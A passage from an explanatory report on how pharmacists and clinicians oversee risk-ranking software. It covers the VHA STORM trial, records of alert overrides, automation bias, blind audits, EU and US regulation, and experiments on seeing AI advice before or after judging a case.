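After adjustment for differences between centres, months and patients, the mandate added an average of 0.5 safety measures per patient (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.61). The ten possible measures included naloxone kits, drug screens, suicide safety plans, addiction treatment and a signed consent form. The consent form counted as much as addiction treatment, so the average doesn't measure how much care improved.

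Recorded harm did not fall. The small rise in suicide-related events disappeared after adjustment, and none of the nine kinds of serious event changed significantly. The share of patients with any serious event is 12.2% in both groups in the paper's text but 11.5% in both groups in a table. The table's counts can't be right, because it lists 4,827 such patients without the mandate, more than the total of 4,073 for the nine events counted separately. The text's 12.2% is compatible with the separate counts.

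More than half of those recorded events were falls, which a review of overdose and suicide risk might do little to prevent. Overdoses were rare enough that the trial could have missed a useful reduction. Staff may also have recorded more harm because of the mandate, since VHA's records include only events its staff learn about, and reviewed patients may see those staff more often.

### Did the mandate save lives?

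After adjustment, the odds of death within about four months were 22% lower with the trial's mandate than without it (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94). The unadjusted death rate was slightly higher with the mandate, at 6.9% against 6.7%, so the apparent benefit comes entirely from the adjustment.

There is a good reason to adjust. All the centres began without the mandate and ended with it, so patients covered by it entered the study later on average. If death rates were rising for some other reason, the mandate would look worse than it was. An invented example shows how this can hide a benefit:

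| | First period | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Early centres | 6% of 10,000 patients die, no mandate | 7% of 5,000 die, mandate |
| Late centres | 6% of 10,000 patients die, no mandate | 8.5% of 5,000 die, no mandate |

Overall, 7% of patients with the mandate died, compared with 6.5% of those without it. But the death rate rose by 2.5 percentage points in the late centres and by only one point in the early centres. If the early centres would have followed the late centres' trend without the mandate, the mandate prevented 1.5 deaths per 100 patients.

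Strombotne and colleagues make this kind of comparison with a statistical model that adjusts for the month, the centre and each patient's characteristics. The patients covered by the mandate included slightly more people with advanced cancer (7.0% against 6.1%) and fewer with alcohol problems (27.6% against 34.2%). Later entrants may also have been sicker in ways the records don't capture. Many of the first patients had presumably been at high risk for some time, whereas someone who crossed the threshold later may have recently had a crisis.

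The unadjusted figures are also biased against the mandate because the researchers stopped counting deaths among patients without it when their centre adopted it. If a patient entered a month before the switch, their death was counted only if it happened within that month, while deaths among patients with the mandate were counted for about four months.

The adjusted result therefore deserves more weight than the raw death rates. But it depends on whether the model estimated the trend correctly, and there were only six months in which some centres had switched and others had not.

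The trial also did not set out to test the effect on deaths. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy*, predicts a reduction in serious adverse events. The researchers added deaths as an exploratory outcome after the trial had begun. They had a sensible reason, since VHA learns of deaths even among patients who have stopped using its services. But testing the nine events, the combined measure and deaths makes 11 tests, which raises the probability that at least one result will look significant by chance. The confidence interval for deaths implies a P value of about 0.008, which is above the threshold of about 0.0045 set by the strictest correction for 11 tests.

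The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Among patients covered by the mandate, 6.9% died, and if the odds ratio is right, about 8.7% would have died without it. The mandate therefore prevented 1.8 deaths per 100 patients while adding only about 26 reviews per 100 patients. If the reviews were responsible for the whole benefit, every 100 extra reviews prevented about seven of the nine or so deaths that would otherwise have occurred in four months. It is hard to believe that looking over a patient's record and adding a safety measure or two could prevent so many deaths, especially among people with an average age of 58 and many other illnesses.

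The "very high" label may have changed how doctors treated patients even when nobody documented a review, or the teams may have reviewed the patients closest to death. The true effect could also be much smaller. With the smallest effect within the confidence interval, 100 extra reviews would have prevented between one and two deaths, which is easier to believe. The trial is strong evidence that mandating review leads to more reviews and somewhat more care, but weak evidence that it saves lives.

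### Patients whose opioids stopped

A later analysis of the same trial found an effect in the opposite direction. *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (Auty, Barr and Frakt, 2023) examined 28,251 VHA patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction) during the trial. It compared those diagnosed at centres with the wider mandate to those diagnosed at centres without it. The mandate raised the odds of death within 90 days by 74% (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87). Serious adverse events did not change significantly.

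The increase was largest among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none in the 90 days after it. Their odds of death were nearly six times as high with the mandate, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.85 to 18.58). One explanation is that reviewers noticed signs of addiction and doctors responded by stopping the prescription. A patient who suddenly loses a prescribed opioid may go into withdrawal or turn to street drugs of unknown strength.

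This is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it, because the trial randomised only which centres were under the mandate. If reviews led doctors to diagnose addiction in people they would otherwise have missed, the patients diagnosed under the mandate may already have differed from those diagnosed without it. The group whose prescriptions stopped is even harder to interpret. A patient who died a week after diagnosis would have had little chance to collect another prescription, and would probably be counted in this group whatever the doctor intended. That would happen with or without the mandate, so it doesn't explain the difference, but it means that some of these patients may never have had their opioids withdrawn.

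Both results can be true, since a review could help most patients and endanger a few. Both could also be partly due to chance. For pharmacists, a needless review can harm patients as well as waste staff time. In most outreach, a commission error leads to an unnecessary phone call. But if the software labels a patient "very high risk" and the usual response is to stop a drug, the same error could do real harm.

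### A threat that didn't raise completion

VHA also tested whether pressure would make centres carry out the reviews. It sent half of them, chosen at random, a version of the 2018 notice warning that any centre that had completed fewer than 97% of its reviews after six months would have to write an action plan and accept outside coaching and oversight. The other centres had the same duty to review patients, but their notice omitted the warning.

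The warning did not help. Rogal and colleagues found that 11% of centres with the warning met the 97% target, compared with 30% of those without it. Median completion was 71% with the warning and 78% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022) followed individual patients and also found that those at centres without the warning were significantly more likely to get a review. They found no relationship between the warning and opioid-related harm or death.

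This evidence is too weak to conclude that threats backfire. Some regional managers imposed their own oversight on all their centres, which made the comparison less clear, and six months may have been too short. The target was also a poor measure of effort, because a centre with 18 patients that missed one would score 94% and fail.

Rogal and colleagues examined 68 strategies and found that four were associated with higher completion: monitoring progress and adjusting, adapting the process to local needs, holding an initial training session, and meeting regularly to share lessons. With 68 tests, however, about three would be significant by chance. Completion was also higher at centres whose staff had previously received more one-to-one training on pain and opioids, which clinical pharmacists usually give in VHA.

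Of the people responsible for the reviews at the 89 centres in the survey, 42% were pharmacists. At the VHA hospital system in Orlando, clinical pharmacists set up and led the reviews (Hundley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). STORM is therefore fairly close to pharmacy outreach, except that the team reviews the record and doesn't necessarily contact the patient.

There is little public information about how well the programme works now. VHA reissued its notice in 2019, and AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care quality research, presents STORM as a successful innovation. AHRQ reports that the model identified nearly twice as many of the patients who later had an adverse event as earlier methods did. Practice may be patchier. The Department of Veterans Affairs investigated primary care in Oklahoma City and found that doctors sometimes failed to complete the required monitoring of opioid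 patients, and that staff knew too little about the data tools that could have helped them. The investigation covered only one city, and this finding concerns opioid monitoring in general, not the team reviews.

### Prompting care and catching errors

The STORM trial compared mandatory patient review with no mandate and showed that staff reviewed more patients when review was mandatory. This result does not establish whether staff can tell when the software is wrong, which is the question that matters for automation bias.

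The trial's results can't show whether review teams questioned the algorithm's labels. A team that accepted every "very high" label and handed out a naloxone kit each time would raise the number of reviews and the average number of safety measures. So would a team that read the whole record, decided that a third of the labels were mistaken, and concentrated on the remaining patients.

Knowing what happened to the patients afterwards wouldn't help either. The average predicted risk in the trial was about 8%, so even if the model was perfectly calibrated, about 92 of every 100 patients would have no overdose or suicide-related event during the year. A team that called any one of the 100 a false alarm would probably appear right. The mandate also applied only to the top 5%, so the required review couldn't catch patients whom the model had wrongly ranked below that.

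To find out whether reviewers catch errors, researchers would need to let the software's proposals take effect automatically in some places and require a person's approval in others. They could then count how many bad proposals the reviewers stopped and how many good ones they blocked. No published trial seems to have made this comparison for pharmacy outreach. Utah's prescription pilot could not provide it in its first phase because a physician had to approve every renewal.

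Approval may become a formality. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a 2023 lawsuit in federal court in California, patients alleged that the health insurer Cigna used software to pick out claims for denial and that its doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the complaint, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These are allegations rather than findings, and Cigna disputed them. If the average is even roughly correct, the doctors could not have read the claims or caught mistakes in them.

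Nothing suggests that VHA's teams worked like this. They had a reason to look properly because their review was meant to decide what care to add, whereas the insurer's doctors only had to confirm a refusal. Still, both systems could record a review as complete once somebody had signed it. A centre under pressure to reach 97% could get the same completion rate by reviewing patients more carefully or by writing shorter notes.

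### Pharmacists who shortened the list

A trial of support for taking medicines provides rare evidence of what pharmacists do with an outreach list. In *Clinical Decision Support and Cardiometabolic Medication Adherence*, O’Connor, Haapala and colleagues (2025) studied 5,421 adults with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol at 26 American primary care clinics. An algorithm compared prescriptions with pharmacy records to identify patients whose collected medicine covered less than 80% of days. Patients were eligible only if they also had a clinical need, such as blood pressure above the recommended level.

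The researchers randomly assigned about half of the patients to a two-stage programme. At clinic visits, the patient and doctor each received a printed sheet about the missed medicines. Six months later, the algorithm checked again, and the 1,100 patients who were still missing medicines and still above their targets went on a list for pharmacists to contact.

| What happened to patients on the list | Patients | Share |
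|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist ruled the patient out before any contact | 250 | 22.7% |
| Patient declined or could not be reached | 365 | 33.2% |
| Patient completed the outreach | 485 | 44.1% |

The pharmacists removed more than one in five of the patients the algorithm had selected, which shows that pharmacists who must look at each name before phoning don't simply accept the whole list. This isn't quite an override rate for an outreach ranking, because the list wasn't in order of risk and some removals may have followed from the programme's own rules. These pharmacists rejected the algorithm's choices much more readily than the Boston pharmacists who judged FeelBetter's warnings, perhaps because they had to phone each patient they accepted.

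Whether they were right is unknown because nobody phoned the 250 patients. Most overrides are hard to judge for the same reason. There were reasons to doubt the algorithm. Some patients it marked as missing their medicines told their doctors that they were taking them, and some doctors concluded that the data were wrong. The patients may have been right, or they may have been embarrassed to admit that they had stopped.

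### What happens after a good decision

If all 250 removals were correct, the pharmacists had a list of 850 suitable patients. They completed the outreach with only 57% of them, because the rest could not be reached or said no. In the invented service, pharmacists who overrode the list perfectly found 15 more patients who would benefit from a call. At this completion rate, only about nine of them would complete one. A failed call takes less time than a completed one, so the team could try some other people, but each correct override would still help less than it would if every call were completed.

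More of the potential benefit is lost after the call. A year after joining the trial, 53% of the programme's patients with high blood pressure were collecting their tablets regularly, compared with 47% of those who received usual care. By 18 months, the gap had almost closed, at 50.3% against 49.1%. The programme did not significantly improve regular use of statins at 12 months, and it made no difference to regular use of diabetes drugs.

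Patients in the programme made better use of their blood-pressure tablets, but their blood pressure did not fall more than with usual care. The average fell by 13.8 points in the programme and by 15.2 points with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that some patients may have needed stronger treatment. Even when a pharmacist persuades a patient to take every tablet, the patient's blood pressure will stay too high if the dose is too low.

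The results look better for the patients who qualified for the pharmacists' list. Their odds of collecting blood-pressure tablets regularly were 55% higher than those of similar patients in usual care, and their odds for statins were 43% higher. Their blood sugar also improved slightly more. These figures include people whom the pharmacists removed or couldn't reach, so the effect on those who completed the outreach could be larger. But this comparison was exploratory. Patients whom the printed sheets had helped over the preceding six months were no longer on the list, so those who remained may not have matched the comparison group.

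*Pharmacist-Led Discharge Care to Reduce Postdischarge Health Care Utilization* (Pevnick, Kennelty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that randomised 6,478 hospital stays at two American teaching hospitals. The patients were at least 55 and took either ten or more long-term medicines or three or more from high-risk groups such as anticoagulants and insulin. An automatic daily report listed possible participants, and staff checked each patient's record before enrolling them.

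The pharmacists reviewed the patients' medicines, explained them, corrected the discharge list, informed the family doctor and the local pharmacy, and phoned after the patient had gone home. This took a median of 67 minutes per hospital stay. Within 30 days, 25.6% of their patients had an unplanned emergency visit or hospital stay, compared with 26.4% of those given usual care. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 3.5 percentage points to an increase of 1.7, so the trial found no clear benefit but can't rule out a worthwhile one. An earlier review of similar trials found a 7% relative reduction in readmissions, which is compatible with this result.

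The service probably had less effect because many patients did not receive all of it. Each component reached between 42% and 73% of the patients assigned to the service. Pharmacists completed the follow-up call most often, but much less often told the family doctor or local pharmacy what had changed. Usual care was also better than normal, which probably left pharmacists fewer problems to fix. Staff tried to take a careful medication history from every patient in the trial, and 30% of the comparison group also had their discharge medicines checked.

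The trial's main comparison also included fewer patients than planned. The researchers wanted 9,776 to have a good chance of detecting a reduction of 2.5 points, but they had 4,472 because they could trace visits to other hospitals only for people with traditional Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

The service did seem to benefit one group, patients who scored low on a short assessment of how well they understood and took their medicines. Among low scorers who received the service, 18.3% returned to the same hospital unplanned, compared with 28.8% of low scorers who did not. The researchers had planned in advance to examine this group, and the result held after they corrected for the number of groups tested.

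However, staff spent more time with patients receiving the service, so they recorded the assessment more often in that group. They identified 357 low scorers there and 245 in the comparison group, although random assignment should have produced similar numbers. The extra low scorers may have had milder problems of the kind that staff missed in usual care. If so, including them would have made the service look more effective than it was.

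If the finding is real, it matters for ranking patients. The trial chose people by the number and type of their medicines, criteria that software can easily apply, but the patients who gained most may have been those confused about what they were taking. A pharmacist often discovers this confusion only by talking to the patient. Moving such a patient up the list would be a well-founded override, but only if the pharmacist speaks to the patient before the ranking is used to decide whom to call.

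## How are overrides recorded and checked?

To check whether pharmacists are catching a ranking's errors, a manager has to rely on what the software recorded while they used it. No pharmacy seems to have published its records of how staff overrode an outreach ranking. The nearest published records cover alerts about single prescriptions, and they show that even a huge log can lack most of the information the manager needs.

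### A log of 93,010 overrides

Nine outpatient pharmacies in one American health system use dispensing software that warns pharmacists of possible problems with a prescription, such as a duplicate drug or a dangerous interaction. Between October and December 2024, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 of these alerts, or about 1,011 a day. They typically overrode one or two alerts per prescription check, but in one check they overrode 89.

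To override an alert, the pharmacist clicks one of four reasons and can add a comment.

| Reason | Share of overrides | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician Reviewed | 89.4% | 83,139 |
| Dose Appropriate | 10.0% | 9,323 |
| Benefit Outweighs Risk | 0.5% | 495 |
| Inaccurate Warning | 0.1% | 48 |
| No button, only a comment | under 0.1% | 5 |

"Clinician Reviewed" could mean that the pharmacist read the patient's record, rang the doctor or glanced at the alert. It is also the first of the four buttons, so some pharmacists may click it out of habit.

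The other reasons are also hard to trust. Pharmacists chose "Dose Appropriate" 9,323 times, but only 1,779 of the alerts were about doses, so at least 7,544 of those choices were for other kinds of alerts. Some of them may make sense, because a low dose can make a drug interaction less dangerous.

Clinicians marked only 48 warnings as inaccurate. More than a third of the overridden alerts warned of duplicate therapy, which the software flagged whenever a record listed two prescriptions from the same class of drugs, even if one had expired. Many patients were presumably no longer taking the older drug. A manager who counted the "Inaccurate Warning" clicks would conclude that the software was almost never wrong.

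The comments were more useful, but pharmacists rarely wrote any. They overrode 6,923 alerts about severe or contraindicated drug interactions and explained 78 of those decisions, or 1.1%. The published figure of 1.2% seems to come from adding two rounded percentages. Some pharmacists gave reasons a colleague could check, such as that the patient had taken the combination before without trouble, that one of the drugs dated from years ago, or that the doctor already knew about the risk.

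The log analysis included only the 93,010 alerts that pharmacists overrode, so the override rate can't be calculated from it. The rate would be 98.9% if they had acted on another 1,000 alerts, but 50% if they had acted on another 93,010. Nobody assessed whether the overrides were justified or whether any patient came to harm.

The log shows that these pharmacists dismissed a great many alerts and seldom said why. The alerts that took up their time were mostly warnings about duplicate therapy and about food, which made up 65% of the total. But the log can't show whether a pharmacist who dismissed an alert about a severe interaction without comment was careless or had good reasons and no time to type them.

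### What the log of a ranking should contain

A log of an outreach ranking would have the same gaps if it recorded only the patients staff removed. It needs a row for every patient the software ranked, with the following details.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | An update can change who is at the top, so overrides before and after it may not be comparable |
| Score and rank as displayed | A score recalculated later may differ from the one the pharmacist saw |
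| What staff opened | A pharmacist who opened only the list had little chance of noticing an error |
| The choice | Removing a patient, postponing a call and running out of time are different things |
| The reason | A colleague can check a specific fact, such as a stopped prescription |
| The time of each step | Dozens of approvals within a minute suggest that nobody read the records |
| The contact made | A patient who never answered the phone received no help from being ranked correctly |
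| The later outcome | The call may have led to a change in treatment, or the patient may have gone into hospital |

Override records can easily leave out the score as it was displayed. In Allegheny County, researchers could study how call workers responded to faulty scores only because they had both the displayed scores and the corrected ones. If the county had saved only the corrected scores, a worker who sensibly distrusted a falsely low score would have seemed to be following the software.

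If the software writes a summary beside each name, the log should keep that text as well. The Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) cites a test in which a language model drafted clinical notes. The model left out 3.5% of the sentences that contained relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions might have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A pharmacist who removed a patient from the list because of such an omission made a reasonable decision on incomplete information, but an auditor who saw only the patient's full record would blame the pharmacist.

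The record needs a row for each patient whom staff accepted, because the acceptance rate can't be calculated without them, and for each patient whom staff never opened, because some of them are silent overrides. In the invented service, each ranking would produce 2,000 rows, including 1,850 for patients who never appeared on the screen. Software can save almost all of this automatically.

The reason for an override is the main thing a pharmacist has to enter by hand. At the nine pharmacies, a one-minute explanation of each override would have taken about 1,550 hours in total over three months, so it isn't surprising that the pharmacists clicked a button instead. An outreach team makes far fewer decisions. If it removes ten patients from a list of 100, writing a sentence about each of them takes about ten minutes in total, roughly a third of the time the statin project spent on one patient.

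Buttons can still help if they are specific. The researchers at the nine pharmacies suggested "Discussed with Provider" and "Patient Tolerated Previously". For a ranking, a "ran out of time" button would be as important, because staff would otherwise have to invent a clinical reason for a patient they never reached.

Even a complete log is only indirect evidence of what staff were thinking. A pharmacist can open a discharge letter without reading it, and an experienced colleague may spot the important line in five seconds. Staff who know that managers count opened records may also open every record briefly, just as the Veterans Health Administration's centres could have met their target for completed reviews by writing shorter notes.

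### Who reads the log

Three pharmacists from the nine pharmacies' own organisation analysed the overrides. One sorted the comments into themes, and the other two checked the result. This was the first such analysis since the health system introduced the software about three and a half years earlier. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, recommended in 2017 that pharmacies periodically check their systems for false and unimportant alerts.

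The three mainly wanted to improve the alerts. They proposed removing food warnings from the pharmacist's check and limiting duplicate-therapy warnings to recent prescriptions, such as those from the past 120 days. Mayo Clinic surveyed its pharmacists with a similar aim. Both reviews could make the software less annoying and perhaps safer, but neither tested whether pharmacists had followed wrong advice.

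The experience of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) suggests that relying on staff to report the software's errors isn't enough. The VA's health service shares an incident-reporting system with the Department of Defense, and the system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The VA's Office of Inspector General searched it for any mention of AI and found none, although clinical staff were using AI chat tools to draft notes and summarise patients' care.

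The reporting system would probably have missed problems caused by the tools, though there may have been few. Its list of causes had no entry for AI, and staff may classify an incident by what happened to the patient. The department also could not identify which records a chat tool had helped to write. After the inspector general raised the problem, the department's patient-safety centre planned to add a category for AI.

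A pharmacy would face the same difficulty with a ranking. If the woman at rank 900 had a serious bleed, the hospital would report it as caused by an anticoagulant. Nobody filling in the form would know that a pharmacy's software had ranked her too low for a call. Somebody at the pharmacy would have to compare hospital admissions with the saved rankings to find her.

There seem to be no published examples of a pharmacy regularly reviewing overrides of an outreach ranking in this way. Ideally, the reviewer would be a pharmacist who didn't make the decisions, working with someone who can get the software changed. The ranking's vendor could help, but it has an interest in the result. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, Doctronic itself rated how risky its disagreements with clinicians were.

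### An audit with blind reviewers

The log contains only decisions made with the ranking in view, so measuring automation bias also takes blind review. The invented service could run an audit in four steps:

1. The software saves the ranking and the patients' records as they stand that morning. Otherwise, reviewers might see information that arrived later.
2. The pharmacists work through the top 100 as usual and mark the patients they would remove. For the audit, the team calls all 100 anyway, so that it also learns about the patients marked for removal.
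3. Other pharmacists read the same 100 records without scores or ranks and mark the patients they would remove. The team mixes in 100 records drawn at random from the rest of the register, so that reviewers can't assume every patient ranked highly.
4. After the calls, an assessor who knows neither the ranks nor the earlier decisions judges which patients benefited.

Suppose the assessor correctly finds that 55 of the top 100 patients did not benefit. The results might look like this:

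| | Pharmacists who saw the rank | Blind reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, of the 55 who did not benefit | 6 (11%) | 25 (45%) |
| Removed, of the 45 who did benefit | 2 (4%) | 9 (20%) |
| Total removed | 8 | 34 |
| Share of removals that were right | 75% | 74% |

The blind reviewers caught 45% of the needless calls, and the pharmacists who saw the rank caught 11%. The gap of about 35 percentage points is the audit's estimate of automation bias. With only 55 patients, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 19 to 50 points. The true uncertainty is greater because the result also depends on which pharmacists took part, and there were only a few.

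The share of removals that were right is almost the same in both groups, so a manager who looked only at this figure would see no sign of automation bias. The pharmacists who saw the rank rarely removed patients, though they were usually right when they did.

Calling all 100 patients would also show that the pharmacists had left 49 needless calls on the list, but not why. The blind reviewers left 30 needless calls, so seeing the rank may account for 19 of the 49. The other 30 patients perhaps seemed to need help until somebody spoke to them. Without the blind reviewers, the team couldn't separate these two groups or use the log to estimate the bias.

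The estimate of 35 points may still be too high. A high rank is evidence that a patient needs a call, so pharmacists who can see it should be more reluctant to remove people. The blind reviewers also removed more patients who did benefit, which suggests they were more willing to remove patients in general. To allow for this, the team could ask the blind reviewers to order their removals by confidence, then count only the eight they were most confident about. If six of those eight were right, the two groups would be equally good at choosing whom to remove, and the difference would be in how much doubt they needed before removing someone.

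Even a large bias may have little effect on how many patients benefit. Suppose the team had acted on the removals and replaced each removed patient with an average patient from ranks 101 to 150, where 30% would benefit. The pharmacists who saw the rank would lose two useful calls and gain 2.4, for a total of 45.4. The blind reviewers would lose nine and gain 10.2, for a total of 46.2. Removing this bias would therefore help less than one more patient per 100 calls, unless the team could find better replacements further down the list.

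At five minutes a record, the blind reviewers would need about 17 hours to read all 200, more than a third of the time the team has for its 100 calls. That is too long to repeat for every ranking but might be manageable once or twice a year. The reviewers may also find patients in the 100 extra records whom the ranking has missed.

### European rules on oversight and logs

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight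 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

A hospital could meet these duties without finding out how many errors its staff catch, because none of the three articles requires anyone to compare staff decisions with blind review or measure how often staff follow wrong output. Article 14 does require that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and a regulator might one day interpret that as requiring proof. Article 12 lists specific log contents, such as who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification systems, so it doesn't expressly require a log of pharmacists' choices and reasons.

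Many outreach rankings may not count as high-risk. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), one way for AI to qualify is to be a medical device or a safety component of one, and also to need assessment by an outside body. Whether a ranking is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Software that helps pharmacists decide on a patient's treatment is more likely to count as a medical device than software that only schedules calls.

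The other way for a system to count as high-risk is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they expressly treat software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk and exclude tools for managing medical appointments. A pharmacy's call list resembles both in some ways. It ranks patients by need, but they aren't emergencies, so it probably isn't the kind of triage that Annex III covers.

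An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems from the original general date of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. National Law Review includes medical devices in the later group, so the duties would most likely apply to a high-risk outreach ranking from August 2028.

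The EU amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI intended only for purposes such as convenience or efficient service. That shouldn't exempt a ranking that is itself a medical device, because it doesn't also have to be a safety component to be covered.

The same regulation weakens a duty for all AI systems, including those that aren't high-risk. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. A hospital might meet the new duty with a training session about automation bias, even if pharmacists got no better at noticing wrong ranks.

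### American rules on oversight and logs

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance the agency issued on 29 January, explains which software isn't a device under US law. One of the four conditions for not being a device is that health professionals, including pharmacists, can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

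To meet this condition, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it uses and how well it performed in studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. A ranking that displayed only a name and a score would probably fail. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because it doesn't show the main factors behind its recommendations.

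FDA defines automation bias, describes both commission and omission errors, and warns that the bias grows when people must act urgently. But it mainly considers whether the software gives professionals the means to check a recommendation. FDA says in its guidance that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but it doesn't recommend logging whether staff agreed with the software. Giving staff a way to review recommendations can therefore help exempt a product from device regulation, even without evidence that they review them.

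It isn't clear how FDA would classify an outreach ranking. The prioritised lists in its examples contain treatments or tests for one patient, whereas an outreach ranking lists patients for a pharmacist to contact. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a tool that predicts future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. But it regards software that predicts admission for heart failure from daily heart rate and similar readings as a device, partly because it considers those decisions urgent. A score that predicts hospital admission within 90 days resembles both in some ways.

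Explaining each recommendation also does little for patients below the cut-off. The software could flag that it couldn't read the discharge letter of the woman at rank 900, but nobody would see the flag.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. This policy doesn't bind private pharmacies. According to VA OIG, AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health and safety. Examples include diagnosing patients, assessing their risk and choosing their treatment.

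The safeguards come closer than the European or FDA rules to requiring evidence. Agencies have to test the AI before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor its performance and harms, and ensure that staff are adequately trained and assessed. They also have to provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency could include the reviewers in its tests and measure how many errors they catch, but the safeguards don't specifically require this. It could instead test the software alone and name the person responsible for oversight.

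Much depends on what counts as a "principal basis" for a decision. If a pharmacist has the final say, an agency might argue that the ranking is only advice. The inspectors who wrote the report argued something similar about their own use of Microsoft's Copilot chat tool. They used it to review interviews and other evidence, checked its output against the originals, and concluded that this use wasn't high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. They may well be right about their own case, but if having a reviewer were always enough to make a use not high-impact, a team that approved every proposal unread could avoid the safeguards meant to catch that behavior.

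The Department of Veterans Affairs had applied the safeguards to a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, but not to two general chat tools that staff were using for similar work. Leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed individual users' responsibility. The department's Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison because the chat tools write new text that can end up in a patient's record.

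The department also runs REACH VET, a programme much closer to pharmacy outreach. Its model identifies veterans in the top 0.1% of predicted suicide risk so that staff can offer them help, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*. A department spokesman said that staff always make the decisions about patient care, in response to the inspector general's earlier warning about chat tools. That describes who has authority, but the department would need a log and a blind audit to show what difference staff make.

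The inspector general recommended that the health service define which clinical uses of chat tools it permits, consider extending the high-impact safeguards to them, and monitor AI risks through its patient-safety programmes. The service accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full. It plans to finish the work by April 2027, including rules for testing the tools before use and monitoring them afterwards.

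## Which changes to the review help staff catch more errors?

If an audit shows that pharmacists miss errors when they can see the rank, their team then has to change how they work. Researchers have tried several ways to make people check automated advice more carefully, but none of these experiments seems to have used a pharmacy outreach ranking. Most tested physicians on written cases, and some tested members of the public.

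The results so far are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, but that the effects of many other factors varied between studies.

### Judging the patient before seeing the rank

The software could show the day's patients in random order with their ranks hidden. The pharmacist would read each record and mark "call" or "don't call" before seeing the rank, and could then change the answer. In a blind audit, other people judge the patients, but here the same pharmacist also makes the real decision.

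Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order on members of the public. In their first experiment, 150 Spanish participants judged three mock criminal cases from witness statements, and a supposed AI system estimated the defendant's guilt. About half gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's estimate, and the rest afterwards. In the last case, the AI's estimate contradicted the witness statements.

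Of those who judged that case before seeing the wrong advice, 66.2% gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first. The first group then had to look at the advice and confirm or change their verdict. After that, only 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Few people adopted the AI's verdict. In the group that judged first, 32 of 74 gave the right final answer and 10 accepted the AI's wrong one, so the other 32 must have chosen the only remaining option, a medium probability of guilt. The advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it reversed their view. In outreach, a pharmacist who becomes unsure about removing a patient from the list will probably not do it, so doubt alone could lead to a needless call.

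The second experiment had 260 participants and nine clearer cases, three of them with wrong advice. After seeing the advice, 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three of these cases, compared with 29.5% of the others. Agudo and colleagues cite a more favourable experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier ingredients for a meal. People who answered before seeing wrong advice followed it less, but still followed some of it.

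Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after making their own assessment of written cases. Average scores were 85% for those who saw the AI first and 82% for those who saw it second, which isn't a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

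The researchers didn't plant any wrong advice, so the trial can't show which order helps physicians catch errors. It does suggest that delaying good advice has a downside. Physicians who judged first also took 57 seconds longer per case on average, though this difference could also be due to chance. If a pharmacist needed that much longer for each of 100 patients, the team would lose about 95 minutes, enough time for three calls.

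Letting staff ask for the score only when they want it may not help either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 study of a very different task, people followed both correct and incorrect advice more often when they had asked for it than when it was already on the screen. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's mistakes but made more errors where the AI would have been right.

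Judging first may be worth the three calls mainly because it creates a record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends saving the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for decisions that changed from correct to incorrect. A pharmacy that did this could see how often its pharmacists abandoned a good decision after seeing the rank, without organising a separate audit each time.

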